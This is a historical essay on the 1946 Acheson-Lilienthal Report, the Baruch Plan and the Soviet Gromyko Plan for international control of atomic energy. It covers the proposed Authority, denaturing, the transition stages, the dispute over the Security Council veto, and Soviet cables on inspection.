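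The consultants acknowledged that the power reactors were the doubtful case. A government that seized the fuel from one would have to shut down the reactor, remove the fuel's radioactive waste, purify the fuel in a separate plant and then build a weapons plant. The consultants estimated that making a small number of bombs would take "some two or three years". Power reactors could run only on material from dangerous plants, which also produced large amounts of usable heat. The consultants therefore estimated that the international body would generate about half of the world's atomic power.

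The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also predicted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, because new discoveries could make a safe activity dangerous. It argued that a control body unable to spot such changes did not deserve confidence.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The Atomic Development Authority, an agency under the United Nations with a charter and an international staff, would own the dangerous activities. The consultants gave it work to do as well as rules to enforce, and their account of that work is available at Atomic Archive.

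The Authority's first job would be to control raw materials. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and do all the mining. It would also run the refineries, hold the stockpiles and sell by-products such as radium and vanadium through normal commercial channels. Its geologists would need access to every country to survey for ore. The consultants hoped this access would narrow as surveyors ruled areas out, though the Authority would keep the right to return.

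The Authority would also own and run the plants that make fissionable material, including Oak Ridge and Hanford, and build new ones. Although the plan aimed to get rid of atomic bombs, the Authority's laboratories would study them, among other subjects. The consultants argued that not knowing what a new weapon might do was dangerous, and that the Authority could police the field only if it was the first to learn of any change.

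States and private bodies would need a licence for the activities left to them. The Authority would lease them fuel for research reactors and later for power stations. It would keep ownership of the fuel, and the lease would give its staff the right to enter the sites. The inspectors would be engineers who also advised on running the reactor, so the host would have a reason to welcome them. The only other large-scale inspection the consultants planned was of raw materials.

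As an owner, the Authority could also do things that an inspector could not, such as leaving an ore deposit in the ground because its output was hard to audit, or choosing one enrichment method over another because cheating was easier to detect with it. The consultants thought that combining development with control at the planning stage was one of the plan's main strengths.

A state might still build a hidden plant somewhere that the Authority's geologists and engineers had no right to visit. The consultants suggested that the Authority could take its evidence to the International Court, or a body like it, which could then ask the state to let the Authority in. They admitted that this raised "a host of questions", one of which is what happens if the state refuses. They relied more on the size of the task, because they believed that a programme running from the mine to a militarily useful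 number of bombs involved too many unusual undertakings for any state to hide all of it. Wu adds that they gave little thought to a black market in fissionable material, which would let a state skip most of those undertakings.

### A seizure, step by step

The Authority's legal ownership of the plants would not stop an army from seizing them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report states, in the chapter on organisation that Atomic Archive reproduces, that a United Nations guard at the plants could be little more than a token. For protection, the Authority would distribute its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had an advantage over the others. The charter would probably contain the plan for this distribution.

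Suppose the Authority runs a plutonium reactor and keeps a small stockpile in each of three rival countries, A, B and C, and the government of A decides to seize the reactor and stockpile on its soil.

- **The day of the seizure.** A's soldiers push past the guard. The reactor has an international staff, so the news is out almost at once. Nobody has to debate A's motives, because interfering with the Authority's plant is the violation.
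- **What A has gained.** It holds a reactor and some material. The Authority has kept the stock as small as it sensibly can, with as much of it as possible in a form unsuitable for bombs. A has no lawful bomb factory and has to build one. The consultants estimated that "a year or more" would pass before it had enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.
- **What B and C can do.** They can take over the plants on their own soil and start on the same work at nearly the same time. They can also attack A with ordinary forces while it still has no bombs to threaten them with.

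State A has lost the advantage of surprise and gained hardly any lead. Arms controllers now call this kind of move breakout, in which a state leaves or cheats on an agreement to get the forbidden weapon before others can respond. The consultants' design would have given the other states a year's warning and the means to act on it.

The example also shows what the plan took for granted. The estimate of a year assumes that the government starts preparing on the day of the seizure. A government that had planned the seizure would already have trained its bomb designers and equipped a workshop, and a workshop is far easier to hide than a plant like Hanford. A fourth country with no plant of its own would have to rely on B and C for protection. If B and C responded by making bombs, the result would be the arms race that the plan was meant to prevent, although the three countries would start it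 on more equal terms.

With Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos all in the United States, the consultants wrote, other nations could rely for their security only on American good intentions or secret atomic programmes of their own. Countries afraid of the United States would feel safer only when the Authority ran similar plants inside their borders. For the Soviet Union, that meant a plant like Hanford on Soviet soil. This would have been the largest American concession in the plan.

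### Denaturing and the correction of April 1946

The reactors the report classed as safe were safe because their fuel was denatured. Denaturing mixes fissionable material with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different weight, that makes it unsuitable for bombs but leaves it usable as fuel. Uranium-235, for example, can be denatured with uranium-238. Chemical processing cannot separate the two isotopes, so a government that wanted the pure material back would need a separation plant.

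Of the three kinds of safe activity, research reactors and power reactors would both run on denatured fuel, and only tracers did not need it. If denaturing failed, the Authority would have to take over the power reactors, and the plan would move towards the complete monopoly that the consultants had thought nobody would accept. When the Report came out, Time called the passage on denaturing its "heart & soul".

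The consultants had been fairly careful in what they said about denaturing. They wrote that denatured material was useless for bombs by any method then known, that removing the denaturant was possible but would take a large effort, and that future discoveries might change these conclusions. Secrecy prevented them from explaining how denaturing worked, and some readers concluded that science had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless.

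The government corrected this impression within two weeks. Groves called together twelve leading scientists from the Manhattan Project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had both signed the Report. The Department of State (1946) published their statement on 9 April. The scientists wrote that control based on denaturing alone would not be adequate, and that the Report had never claimed it would be. Building separation plants and purifying enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A state that already had such plants would need only some months. The scientists therefore warned against counting on denaturing for even a year's delay, unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They added that denatured material could in some cases still make a bomb, though a much weaker one.

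So denaturing could not stand on its own, but it fitted the rest of the plan quite well. Reversing it required an enrichment plant, which only the Authority could lawfully own, so a government that built one would alert other states. Wu wrote in 1972 that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice after 25 years. That verdict is too harsh for uranium, since ordinary power stations run on uranium with far too much uranium-238 in it to explode, but plutonium has proved much harder to denature.

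### The transition

The consultants had not meant to describe how the world would get from an American monopoly to an international one. Wu reports that in their first draft they said only that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Acheson's committee insisted that they say more. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Acheson wanted to see at each stage whether the others were "playing pool" before the next began. Groves wanted the stages spelled out in detail, to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

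The consultants disliked this. They were realistic about the Soviet Union, but they thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the offer, and they wanted the stages to emerge from negotiation so that the plan would not look like an American product. They gave in because they expected someone else to write the chapter if they refused.

Their chapter, which Atomic Archive has in full, separates steps that had to come in a particular order for the plan to work from steps whose order governments could settle by bargaining. Control of raw materials, for example, had to come first because everything else depended on it. The open questions included when the United States would hand over or close its stocks of ore, Oak Ridge and Hanford, its bombs, its stocks of bomb material, and Los Alamos.

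Information would go out in three releases:

- During the talks in the UNAEC, the United States would disclose enough theory for the other delegates to judge the plan, and to see that nobody was holding back anything important.
- Once governments had ratified a charter and the Authority was ready to start work, it would receive everything it needed for each field as it entered it, beginning with raw materials.
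- Information for the later stages, including research on weapons, would wait until the Authority reached them.

In its covering letter, Acheson's committee split the middle release in two. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when it was established, and the industrial know-how only when it was ready to run plants. In both versions, the design of the bomb would be released last.

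The United States would have given up very little in the first release. A committee of seven scientists, including the wartime heads of the main laboratories, had already sorted the project's secrets into those to publish at once, those to publish eventually, and those to keep until there was effective international control. Everything the UNAEC needed was already public or came from the first two groups, which the scientists wanted to publish even without a treaty. Acheson's committee, like the consultants, thought the release might save a well-equipped rival up to a year, but it doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could complete a bomb programme in as little as five years.

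The consultants warned the United States against withholding too much information later on. Once governments had agreed on the stages, it would be obliged to release information at least as fast as the stages required, and an Authority that received too little might never begin to function.

The chapter's central claim is that the order and timing of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the controls but "will not affect" whether they work. This let the consultants leave the schedule to others. The claim is mostly right as engineering, because the Authority could run a mine or a reactor equally well whether it took over in 1948 or 1955.

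The plan is much less convincing as an account of security during the transition. It would protect everyone because a government that seized the Authority's plants on its territory would face others with plants of their own. That protection would not exist until the Authority had built plants outside the United States. The consultants reassured American readers that throughout the transition the plants would "continue to be located within the United States", so that if the plan broke down the country would be "in a favorable position". In their own seizure example, the United States would be country A during those years, and no country B or C would have plants of its own.

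Control of raw materials, which had to come first, would also have fallen more heavily on the Soviet Union. The Authority would have had to send geologists across Soviet territory, and the consultants admitted that access was a political problem as well as a technical one. The United States would have had to give up something too, since it and its partners had spent the war cornering the world's ore. But the consultants accepted that the charter might at first limit the Authority's freedom to move raw materials between countries. The Soviet Union could therefore have been opened to foreign surveyors while the ore, the plants and the bombs all stayed where they were.

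The consultants defended their plan by arguing that the American monopoly would disappear anyway. International control would only speed this up, and in return it would replace secret national programmes with work that everyone could see. They also left room for generosity, writing that the precautions the United States needed would depend on how earnest other governments proved, though those governments would have to show their earnestness first.

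### What the consultants left open

Many of the Report's gaps were deliberate and sensible. The consultants left it to whoever drafted the charter to decide how to pay for mines, finance the Authority and distribute power stations. Three other omissions concerned matters governments were likely to fight over.

The Report contains nothing on punishment. Conant had told the consultants that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one of them thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to discuss the subject. Privately, according to Wu, the consultants expected a violation to lead to war. Baruch objected that without penalties the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal and Acheson agreed but answered that absolute security was impossible. They had a point, since a written penalty would not make it any easier to fight a great power. But a warning helps only if somebody acts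 on it, and the Report did not specify what would happen to a government that cheated.

The consultants suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority, much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, and might approve some changes to the line between safe and dangerous work. They also did not discuss what would happen if one of the Council's five permanent members vetoed a decision. A permanent member caught breaking the rules could stop the Council from acting against it, and could perhaps also stop the Authority from reclassifying an activity that had become dangerous. The plan's danger signals were a partial answer, because they were meant to let countries respond "alone or in concert" without waiting for the Council. Baruch did not think that was enough, and made the veto a central issue in his own version.

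The report's most serious omission was what would happen to the existing bombs. Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would own atomic weapons, but the consultants set no date for this and did not say whether the United States would destroy its bombs or hand them to the Authority. Acheson's committee stressed in its letter that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some later stage, which the American government would choose for itself. The American stockpile was growing so fast that even a three-year transition could have left the country with a far larger arsenal than it had when it proposed the plan.

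The committee justified its silence by arguing that nobody could fix such a date before seeing how the talks went. A less demanding option was the halt to bomb-making that Bush and Groves had suggested only four months earlier. Both men signed the covering letter, which does not mention the idea. During the drafting, Bush had also argued that the stages must be clear enough for other countries to accept the plan. But the Report offered no terms for the stage that mattered most to the Soviet Union.

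## The Baruch Plan: sanctions, the veto and the order of stages

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes, President Truman asked Bernard Baruch to lead the American side at the UNAEC. Baruch was seventy-five, had made a fortune as a financier, and had advised presidents since the First World War. He knew little about atomic energy, and some people thought him unqualified.

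Truman chose Baruch largely because of Congress, which was still arguing about how tightly to restrict atomic information. Wu writes that the administration apparently hoped Baruch could win it more freedom to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing, but only after Baruch promised in a letter that the United States would sign no treaty and release no secrets without safeguards, and would make no agreement that Congress had not approved. Baruch had therefore limited his own freedom to negotiate about two months before the UNAEC first met.

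Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because he feared that everyone would take it for American policy and treat him as a "messenger boy". Truman and Byrnes reassured him that his views would count. Baruch brought in advisers from business, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants declined to stay on under him, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him. Hancock had not wanted the consultants, and complained that scientists carried the rigidity of their own field into politics.

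Six days after Baruch presented the plan, reporters asked President Truman whether he endorsed it, including its position on the veto. He endorsed "all the provisions which are in it", according to the transcript at the Truman Library (1946).

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's proposals in the plan he presented on 14 June 1946. The Authority would still run the dangerous activities, license the safe ones, do all the research on atomic explosives, and spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Baruch changed or added terms on the points that the consultants had left vague or had decided not to discuss.

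| Point | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and does all the mining | The Authority brings uranium and thorium under its "dominion", and the form of control varies with the deposit |
| Plants making fissionable material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them completely and owns what they produce, but need not own the plants |
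| Survey of raw materials | Comes first, because everything else depends on it | One of the Authority's "earliest purposes", and then continuous |
| Punishment | Not discussed | The treaty fixes penalties for five offences |
| Veto | Not discussed | No permanent member may use it to protect a violator |
| Stages | Governments negotiate most of the order | The charter fixes the stages, or the means of passing from one to the next |
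| American bombs | The United States stops making them at a later stage of its own choosing | Production stops and the treaty disposes of existing bombs once control is in effective operation and the penalties are in place |

The change on mines weakened the warning system a little. "Dominion" could have let a company or a state keep mining under the Authority's supervision, so a national mine would no longer have been a violation in itself, and inspectors would have had to check where the ore went. But the change also made the plan easier for mining countries to accept and partly addressed Searls's doubts about managing every deposit.

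The five offences were possessing or using an atomic bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for making one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority. Baruch wanted penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", though he left their severity to the negotiators. He also suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

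Baruch promised more about the bombs than the Report had, but he worded the promise in two ways. Early in the speech he said the United States stood ready to "proscribe and destroy" the weapon if the world joined in a pact. When he came to the terms, he said only that existing bombs would be "disposed of" under the treaty. Some later histories do not distinguish the two wordings and describe a promise to destroy the bombs. Admiral Richmond Turner, one of the American officers at the United Nations, read the terms more strictly that August. He told the delegation that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy anything, and that the public's belief to the contrary might be dangerous.

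### The veto

Baruch said that once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate, and a great power that broke the treaty could use its veto to block its own punishment. Baruch pointed out that earlier treaties had renounced weapons or war without guarantees to back them, and had failed. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, though he proposed removing it only in matters of atomic energy.

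Acheson, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought that removing the veto would make no difference once a treaty had broken down. If the Soviet Union seized a plant, it could use a veto to block a Council resolution condemning the seizure. But with or without the resolution, the other governments would have to decide whether to fight, and they would have the same armies.

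General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, put this argument to the UNAEC late in 1946. He said that military sanctions against a great power would mean "absolute war", whether that power resisted by force or by veto.

Their argument is right about great powers, but a smaller state that broke the treaty might have a permanent member as its patron, and the patron's veto could block sanctions in a dispute well short of a world war. The Charter allows states to defend themselves against an armed attack without the Council's permission, but seizing a plant on one's own soil is not an armed attack. So during the year Baruch was worried about, other governments could not lawfully have used force against a violator whose patron on the Council objected. Baruch's clause would have closed this legal gap, though it is hard to believe that governments expecting an atomic bomb within the year would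 have waited for a lawful vote.

The clause's drawback for the Soviet Union was much clearer. The Council then decided matters by seven votes out of eleven, and the Soviet Union could usually count on very few. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written as the talks broke down in 1948, the sociologist Edward Shils named two parts of the American offer that alarmed Moscow, the presence of foreign inspectors and managers on Soviet territory and the loss of the veto. The Soviet government could at least argue about the terms on which it admitted inspectors, but without the veto, a majority it regarded as hostile could lawfully order its punishment.

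The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to get round the veto dispute by moving the discussion to technical questions, where agreement seemed more likely. Eberstadt then submitted a memorandum that spelled out the limits on the veto in more detail, which kept the quarrel going. Baruch later proposed that the parties agree in advance on punishments for the offences they could define, and that nobody could veto those punishments. Offences that nobody had foreseen would go to the Council under its usual rules. This narrowed his demand, but the French and Canadians were not impressed.

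Baruch's allies voted with him in the end, several with regret. The Chinese delegate said that a unanimous decision might be better. On 30 December the British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, who seldom objected to American proposals, said he had wondered whether different wording on the veto might have won everyone's agreement.

A veto over the Authority's daily work would have been far more serious than a veto over punishment, because a government that could block an inspection could hide a violation until it had a bomb. The two sides were closer on the veto over daily work. Shils reports that in December Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, agreed that control and inspection bodies should follow their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases".

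### The stages, worked through

Baruch gave no schedule in his speech, but he promised that the charter would fix the stages and that the United States would yield control of its activities "to the extent required by each stage". The delegation still had no schedule on 22 August, when it met the American officers attached to the United Nations. The U.S. Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record General Groves's estimate that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped.

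The example below spreads them over five years. The dates and the division into five stages are illustrative. The bomb totals for 1947 to 1949 are the official counts of US bombs, and the example assumes that the United States kept producing bombs at that pace until it handed over its plants. It also assumes that the United States kept its existing ore stockpile until then, and that the Soviet Union had to stop its own bomb project when it gave up its mines.

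| Stage | United States has given | Soviet Union has given | If the Soviet Union leaves, the United States holds | If the United States leaves, the Soviet Union holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1947 | Geological data, access for surveyors | The same, across a closed country | 13 bombs, all its plants, a map of Soviet uranium | Its mines, a better picture of the world's ore |
| Mines, 1948 | Its mines and its contracts for foreign ore | Its mines and its bomb project | 50 bombs, all its plants | Its mines, and a project that has lost time |
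| American plants, 1949 | Oak Ridge, Hanford, stored ore, an end to bomb production | Access to its industry | 170 bombs, and plants on its soil that it can take back | Some industrial know-how |
| Plants abroad, 1950 to 1951 | The know-how to build them | Sites, and permanent foreign staff | 170 bombs, the same plants | A working plant, and a bomb in about 12 months on Baruch's estimate |
| Bombs, end of 1951 | Its bombs, and their design to the Authority | Nothing further | Plants on its soil, experienced bomb-makers | A working plant, and perhaps some knowledge of the design |

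For the first three years, the Soviet Union would have gained almost nothing of military value from the agreement. It would have opened its territory, and perhaps stopped its own project, while the American stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 170. If the United States had withdrawn after the survey, it would also have left with a list of Soviet bombing targets. The Soviet position would have improved only once the Authority had a plant running on Soviet soil.

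Washington saw the last stage as the dangerous one, because once the bombs were gone the Soviet Union would have a plant within reach and a much larger army in Europe. The officers and delegates at the August meeting could not agree on whether a world without bombs would be safer. One adviser pointed out that if no bombs existed, a cheat would have to start from nothing and everyone else would have longer to react. Turner answered that bombs made reprisal faster. General George Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the United Nations. Eberstadt doubted that other nations would accept this, and suggested that the bombs might pass from American trusteeship to a United Nations force before being destroyed.

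They also discussed who would decide that a stage was complete. General Matthew Ridgway thought that the United States should give up its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith at every stage. Hancock replied that the decision could not rest with the United States alone. General Kenney proposed giving it to the Military Staff Committee, the body of officers who advised the Security Council, which would have "the merit of retaining the veto". His proposal would have kept an American veto over disarmament while Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment. Eberstadt called the idea very good, at least for some conditions.

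A different order would have reduced the imbalance at little risk. If the United States had stopped making bombs when the treaty took effect and stored new material as bars, as Bush and Groves had suggested in November 1945, it would have kept about nine bombs and all its plants through the first two stages. It would have remained the only country with bombs, but its lead would not have grown while the Soviet Union opened up. According to the U.S. Department of State notes, nobody at the August meeting proposed this.

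### Wallace's two cards

Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, argued against the stages in a letter of 23 July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with in the atomic talks. The Americans did not know how far its research had got, or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and air bases across half the world. Yet the American plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal both its secrets at once, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. Wallace thought that Americans, if offered the same deal, would have put their real effort into building a bomb.

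Wallace wanted a treaty that set a definite sequence of events for everyone. *Wallace Again*, a newspaper dispatch in Papers Past, reported his view that the United States should seek an agreement even if Moscow preferred to stall until it had caught up.

The letter reached the newspapers in mid-September, during a wider quarrel over policy towards the Soviet Union, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. Baruch met Wallace but could not persuade him that he had got any facts wrong. On 2 October Baruch told a press conference that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes to Baruch's *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" position had created the impasse, and the two men did not meet again.

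Baruch was right that he had promised in June that the charter would fix the stages. Once the United States had learned what the Soviet Union was keeping secret, it would not have been free to decide whether to carry on. But his delegation had no stages to show, and some of the officers advising it wanted exactly the discretion that Wallace accused them of keeping. Even a fixed schedule would have left the order unchanged, with the survey near the beginning and the disposal of the bombs at the end.

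Wallace's letter contains the best answer to his argument. Arguing against a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, he warned that the Red Army would promptly occupy all of continental Europe. The Red Army was thus a strong third card for the Soviets. Bush had insisted on stages for this reason, since the United States had sent its soldiers home. Wallace's image works for atomic energy taken by itself, but neither government was considering it in isolation.

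### American conduct during the offer

Wallace also asked Truman to consider how American actions looked to other countries. He listed $13 billion for the War and Navy Departments, the tests at Bikini and the continued production of bombs. Four things the United States did in 1946 affected how credible its offer was to other countries.

The United States went on making bombs, as Baruch had said it would until control was in effective operation. The stockpile grew by only four bombs between 1946 and 1947, but the government kept its size secret, so other countries could not know how slowly it was growing. The United States would have given up very little by halting production in those first months, and a halt would have been the easiest way to show that it meant to stop.

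**The Bikini tests.** On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the Navy and Army exploded an atomic bomb among a fleet of target ships at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific. They exploded a second on 25 July. The tests broke no promise, and the government let foreign observers watch, including Soviet ones. But the armed services were visibly learning how to fight with a weapon their government was offering to give up, and they used two bombs from a very small stock to do it.

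**Uranium.** Baruch asked every country to report its uranium while the United States and Britain were still secretly buying up the world's ore through their joint trust. The best ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo and typically contained 65 percent uranium. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the wartime authorities had removed the mine from maps, and that the United States kept control of it after the war to deny it to the Soviet Union. Of the four, this undermined the logic of the offer most, because it gave the United States a private hold on the material that the Authority was supposed to control first. It also gave the Americans something valuable to hand over if the talks had got that far.

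The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 helped the offer in some ways. It put the American programme under civilians, and it provided that a treaty approved by Congress would override the Act wherever the two conflicted. But it also made it illegal to help Britain build atomic plants. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed on full collaboration after the war, and in November 1945 Truman had initialled a promise to Britain and Canada of "full and effective cooperation". The Americans soon read this narrowly. In April 1946, before the Act passed, Truman told the British that the promise covered only basic science, not help in building plants. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reported that Attlee was urging the Canadian prime minister to take a strong line on what the phrase meant. Wu explains that Washington refused the help mainly because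 the United Nations Charter would not let it keep such an agreement secret, and public talks on control were about to open.

The break with Britain probably made Moscow more suspicious of the United States. Any government weighing an American promise to give up its bombs in five years could see that the United States had dropped a written promise to its closest ally in about five months. The break could otherwise have reassured Moscow, because Stimson had warned in 1945 that the Anglo-American partnership was feeding Soviet suspicion.

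### Whether the terms were meant to be refused

Baruch's defenders can argue that by the middle of 1946 the bomb was the United States' main counterweight to the Soviet army, and that a country that gives up such a weapon on trust cannot easily regain its position. Groves told the August meeting that it would not be hard to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside one of the larger American factories. If he was right, the warning the consultants relied on was less certain than they thought, and keeping the bombs until inspection had been shown to work was simple caution.

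The need for Senate approval was also a reason to proceed by stages, since a treaty that the Senate rejected would have protected nobody. Baruch reminded the August meeting that Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg had been most emphatic about stages.

There was also some evidence that better terms would not have won Soviet agreement. In October the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". According to the Department of Energy, Lindsay concluded that a halt in bomb-making would not win Soviet consent to inspection. Baruch's delegation also argued seriously in private about whether the world should have any bombs at all, which suggests that its members had not designed the plan to fail.

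Other remarks from the same afternoon support the opposite reading. Hancock said the delegation had "no intention whatever" of compromising on its basic principles, and that he had avoided the word "compromise" in public so as not to look inflexible or suggest that he would bargain. Groves wanted the world to see that Russia had been given every chance to accept, whether or not the delegation expected Russia to do so. If Russia refused, he said, the United States could count on the support of the world, and especially of American scientists, for whatever it did next. Hancock worried that the public might turn against making and using the bomb, and Groves suggested working privately to prevent this.

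Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer later saw the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

Eberstadt's position can support either reading. He opposed even considering a fallback plan, because many people would then think that the delegation had "purposely put forward an original plan which was obviously unacceptable" and really wanted an atomic alliance against Russia. He would hardly have worried about this accusation if it had described the agreed policy. But without a fallback plan, a Soviet refusal of the first offer would end the matter.

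The ten votes for the plan in December are weaker evidence of its fairness than Truman claimed. His *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* called them a tribute to that fairness, but several of the countries that cast them had asked Baruch to soften the plan.

The record shows that Baruch's team had prepared for a refusal and did not much mind one, though it does not show that they wrote the terms in order to have them refused. Caution was a good reason to keep the bombs until the Authority was at work inside the Soviet Union, but a poor reason to fight over the veto, since winning that fight would have protected the United States from very little, or to keep making four bombs a year. Lindsay thought that halting production would change nothing in Moscow. He may have been right, but his evidence was a conversation with one diplomat, and the United States never tried a halt.

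## The Soviet reply and why no agreement was reached

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet plan to the UNAEC on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. The plan began with the disposal of the American bombs, which Baruch had put near the end of a long series of stages, and left until later how to check that states were complying.

### The Gromyko Plan

The centre of the plan was a draft treaty of eight articles. In the first article, Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, asked every party for three pledges:

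- never to use atomic weapons
- not to produce or store them
- to destroy all its atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty coming into force

The treaty would make any breach a very grave crime against humanity, and each state would have six months to pass laws punishing violators severely. It would come into force once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it. It would then bind every state, even those outside the United Nations.

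The three-month deadline applied to the bombs and the six-month deadline to the laws. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the same week, gives the same deadlines.

If the treaty had come into force on 1 January 1947, the United States would have had to destroy about nine bombs by 1 April, and every government would have had to pass its penal laws by 1 July. The Soviet Union would have promised not to build a bomb, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors, so other countries would have had no way to find out whether it was keeping that promise.

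But the text required less of the United States than it seemed to. It banned weapons but did not mention plants or fissionable material, so Oak Ridge and Hanford could have kept running. Shils noted that the Soviets never specified whether destroying a bomb meant exploding it, or removing the fissionable material and scrapping the rest. If removing the material was enough, the United States could have rebuilt its bombs long before the Soviet Union made its first. Shils took this vagueness as a sign that Soviet policymakers had not thought their demand through.

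Gromyko also proposed a committee to work out a system of control and sanctions, which raised hopes of a compromise during the first month. But according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the Department of Energy's technical information office, he insisted that governments consider ways of enforcing the ban only after it was in place. He also rejected any weakening of the veto.

On 24 July Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part, and that each state should punish violations on its own territory. National punishment might deter a smuggler, but the most likely violator was a government, which would not prosecute itself. A week later he tried to correct the impression this had made. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report, he said that the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary, and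 that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection because only cooperation between nations could guarantee security. However, the veto would still have shielded a permanent member from sanctions.

Soviet delegates often pointed to the ban on poison gas, which they said had worked during the war. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) carried the objection that gas stocks had been plentiful before and during the war, so there was little reason to expect a bare ban on atomic weapons to do any better. Those stocks may also have been why the gas ban held, since any army that used gas could expect the same in return. Under the Gromyko Plan, a state that secretly built a bomb would have faced no threat of retaliation in kind.

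### Stalin and Molotov on inspection, autumn 1946

Over the summer the two sides agreed on little except the science. The Soviet delegates joined in a unanimous report that international control was technically feasible. But on 22 October, when the UNAEC discussed a world inventory of uranium and thorium, Gromyko said that national control would be enough, which would in effect have left each government to count its own ore.

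*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, presents Soviet documents showing that Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, already thought this position was a mistake. On 12 October he complained to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. Sixteen days later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway presumes that the timing was not a coincidence.

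On 29 October Molotov told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might one day have atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". He proposed a general reduction of arms in four points, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most important task. None of the points dealt with verification.

American newspapers criticized the omission. On 7 November Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, reported the criticism to Stalin. Molotov suggested a fifth point calling for permanent international control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. He added that if the United Nations adopted it, the Soviet side would have to submit more specific proposals, which it evidently did not have ready.

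Two days later Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, agreed, but wanted separate controls for conventional arms and for atomic energy. He thought control of conventional arms should end once states had made their cuts, because after that it was "not to our advantage", while control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant". He thought it would be better still to adopt an American text on inspection, so that the plan could pass as a Russian-American proposal, but he left the decision to Molotov. On 27 November he approved a slightly reworded version.

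Stalin and Molotov were writing in secret, so their cables are better evidence than their speeches. Stalin accepted international inspection of atomic energy with no time limit and did not object to inspectors on Soviet soil, so it is hard to argue that he rejected inspection in principle. But neither man wrote down what the inspectors would be allowed to see. Molotov's stated reason was bad press, and Stalin's advice was partly about how the proposal would look. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, Stalin may have been picturing inspectors at Oak Ridge. Holloway cautions that the care the two men took over their position does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable.

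### The UNAEC vote and the Soviet proposals of 1947

In New York the new Soviet line made the Americans warier. Shils writes that Baruch's delegation feared Moscow would tie atomic weapons to talks about all other weapons and so delay controls for a long time. The delegation also feared that a proposed census of armaments would include the American stockpile, whose size was secret. Baruch pressed the UNAEC to finish its report quickly, and the commission adopted it on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

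Moscow gave up nothing by abstaining, because the plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where Moscow could veto it. According to a newspaper report of the session reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the two sides were still far apart. The majority wanted a single treaty to ban atomic weapons and set up the controls, while Gromyko asked again that morning for an early ban. In March 1947 the Security Council asked the UNAEC for a second report.

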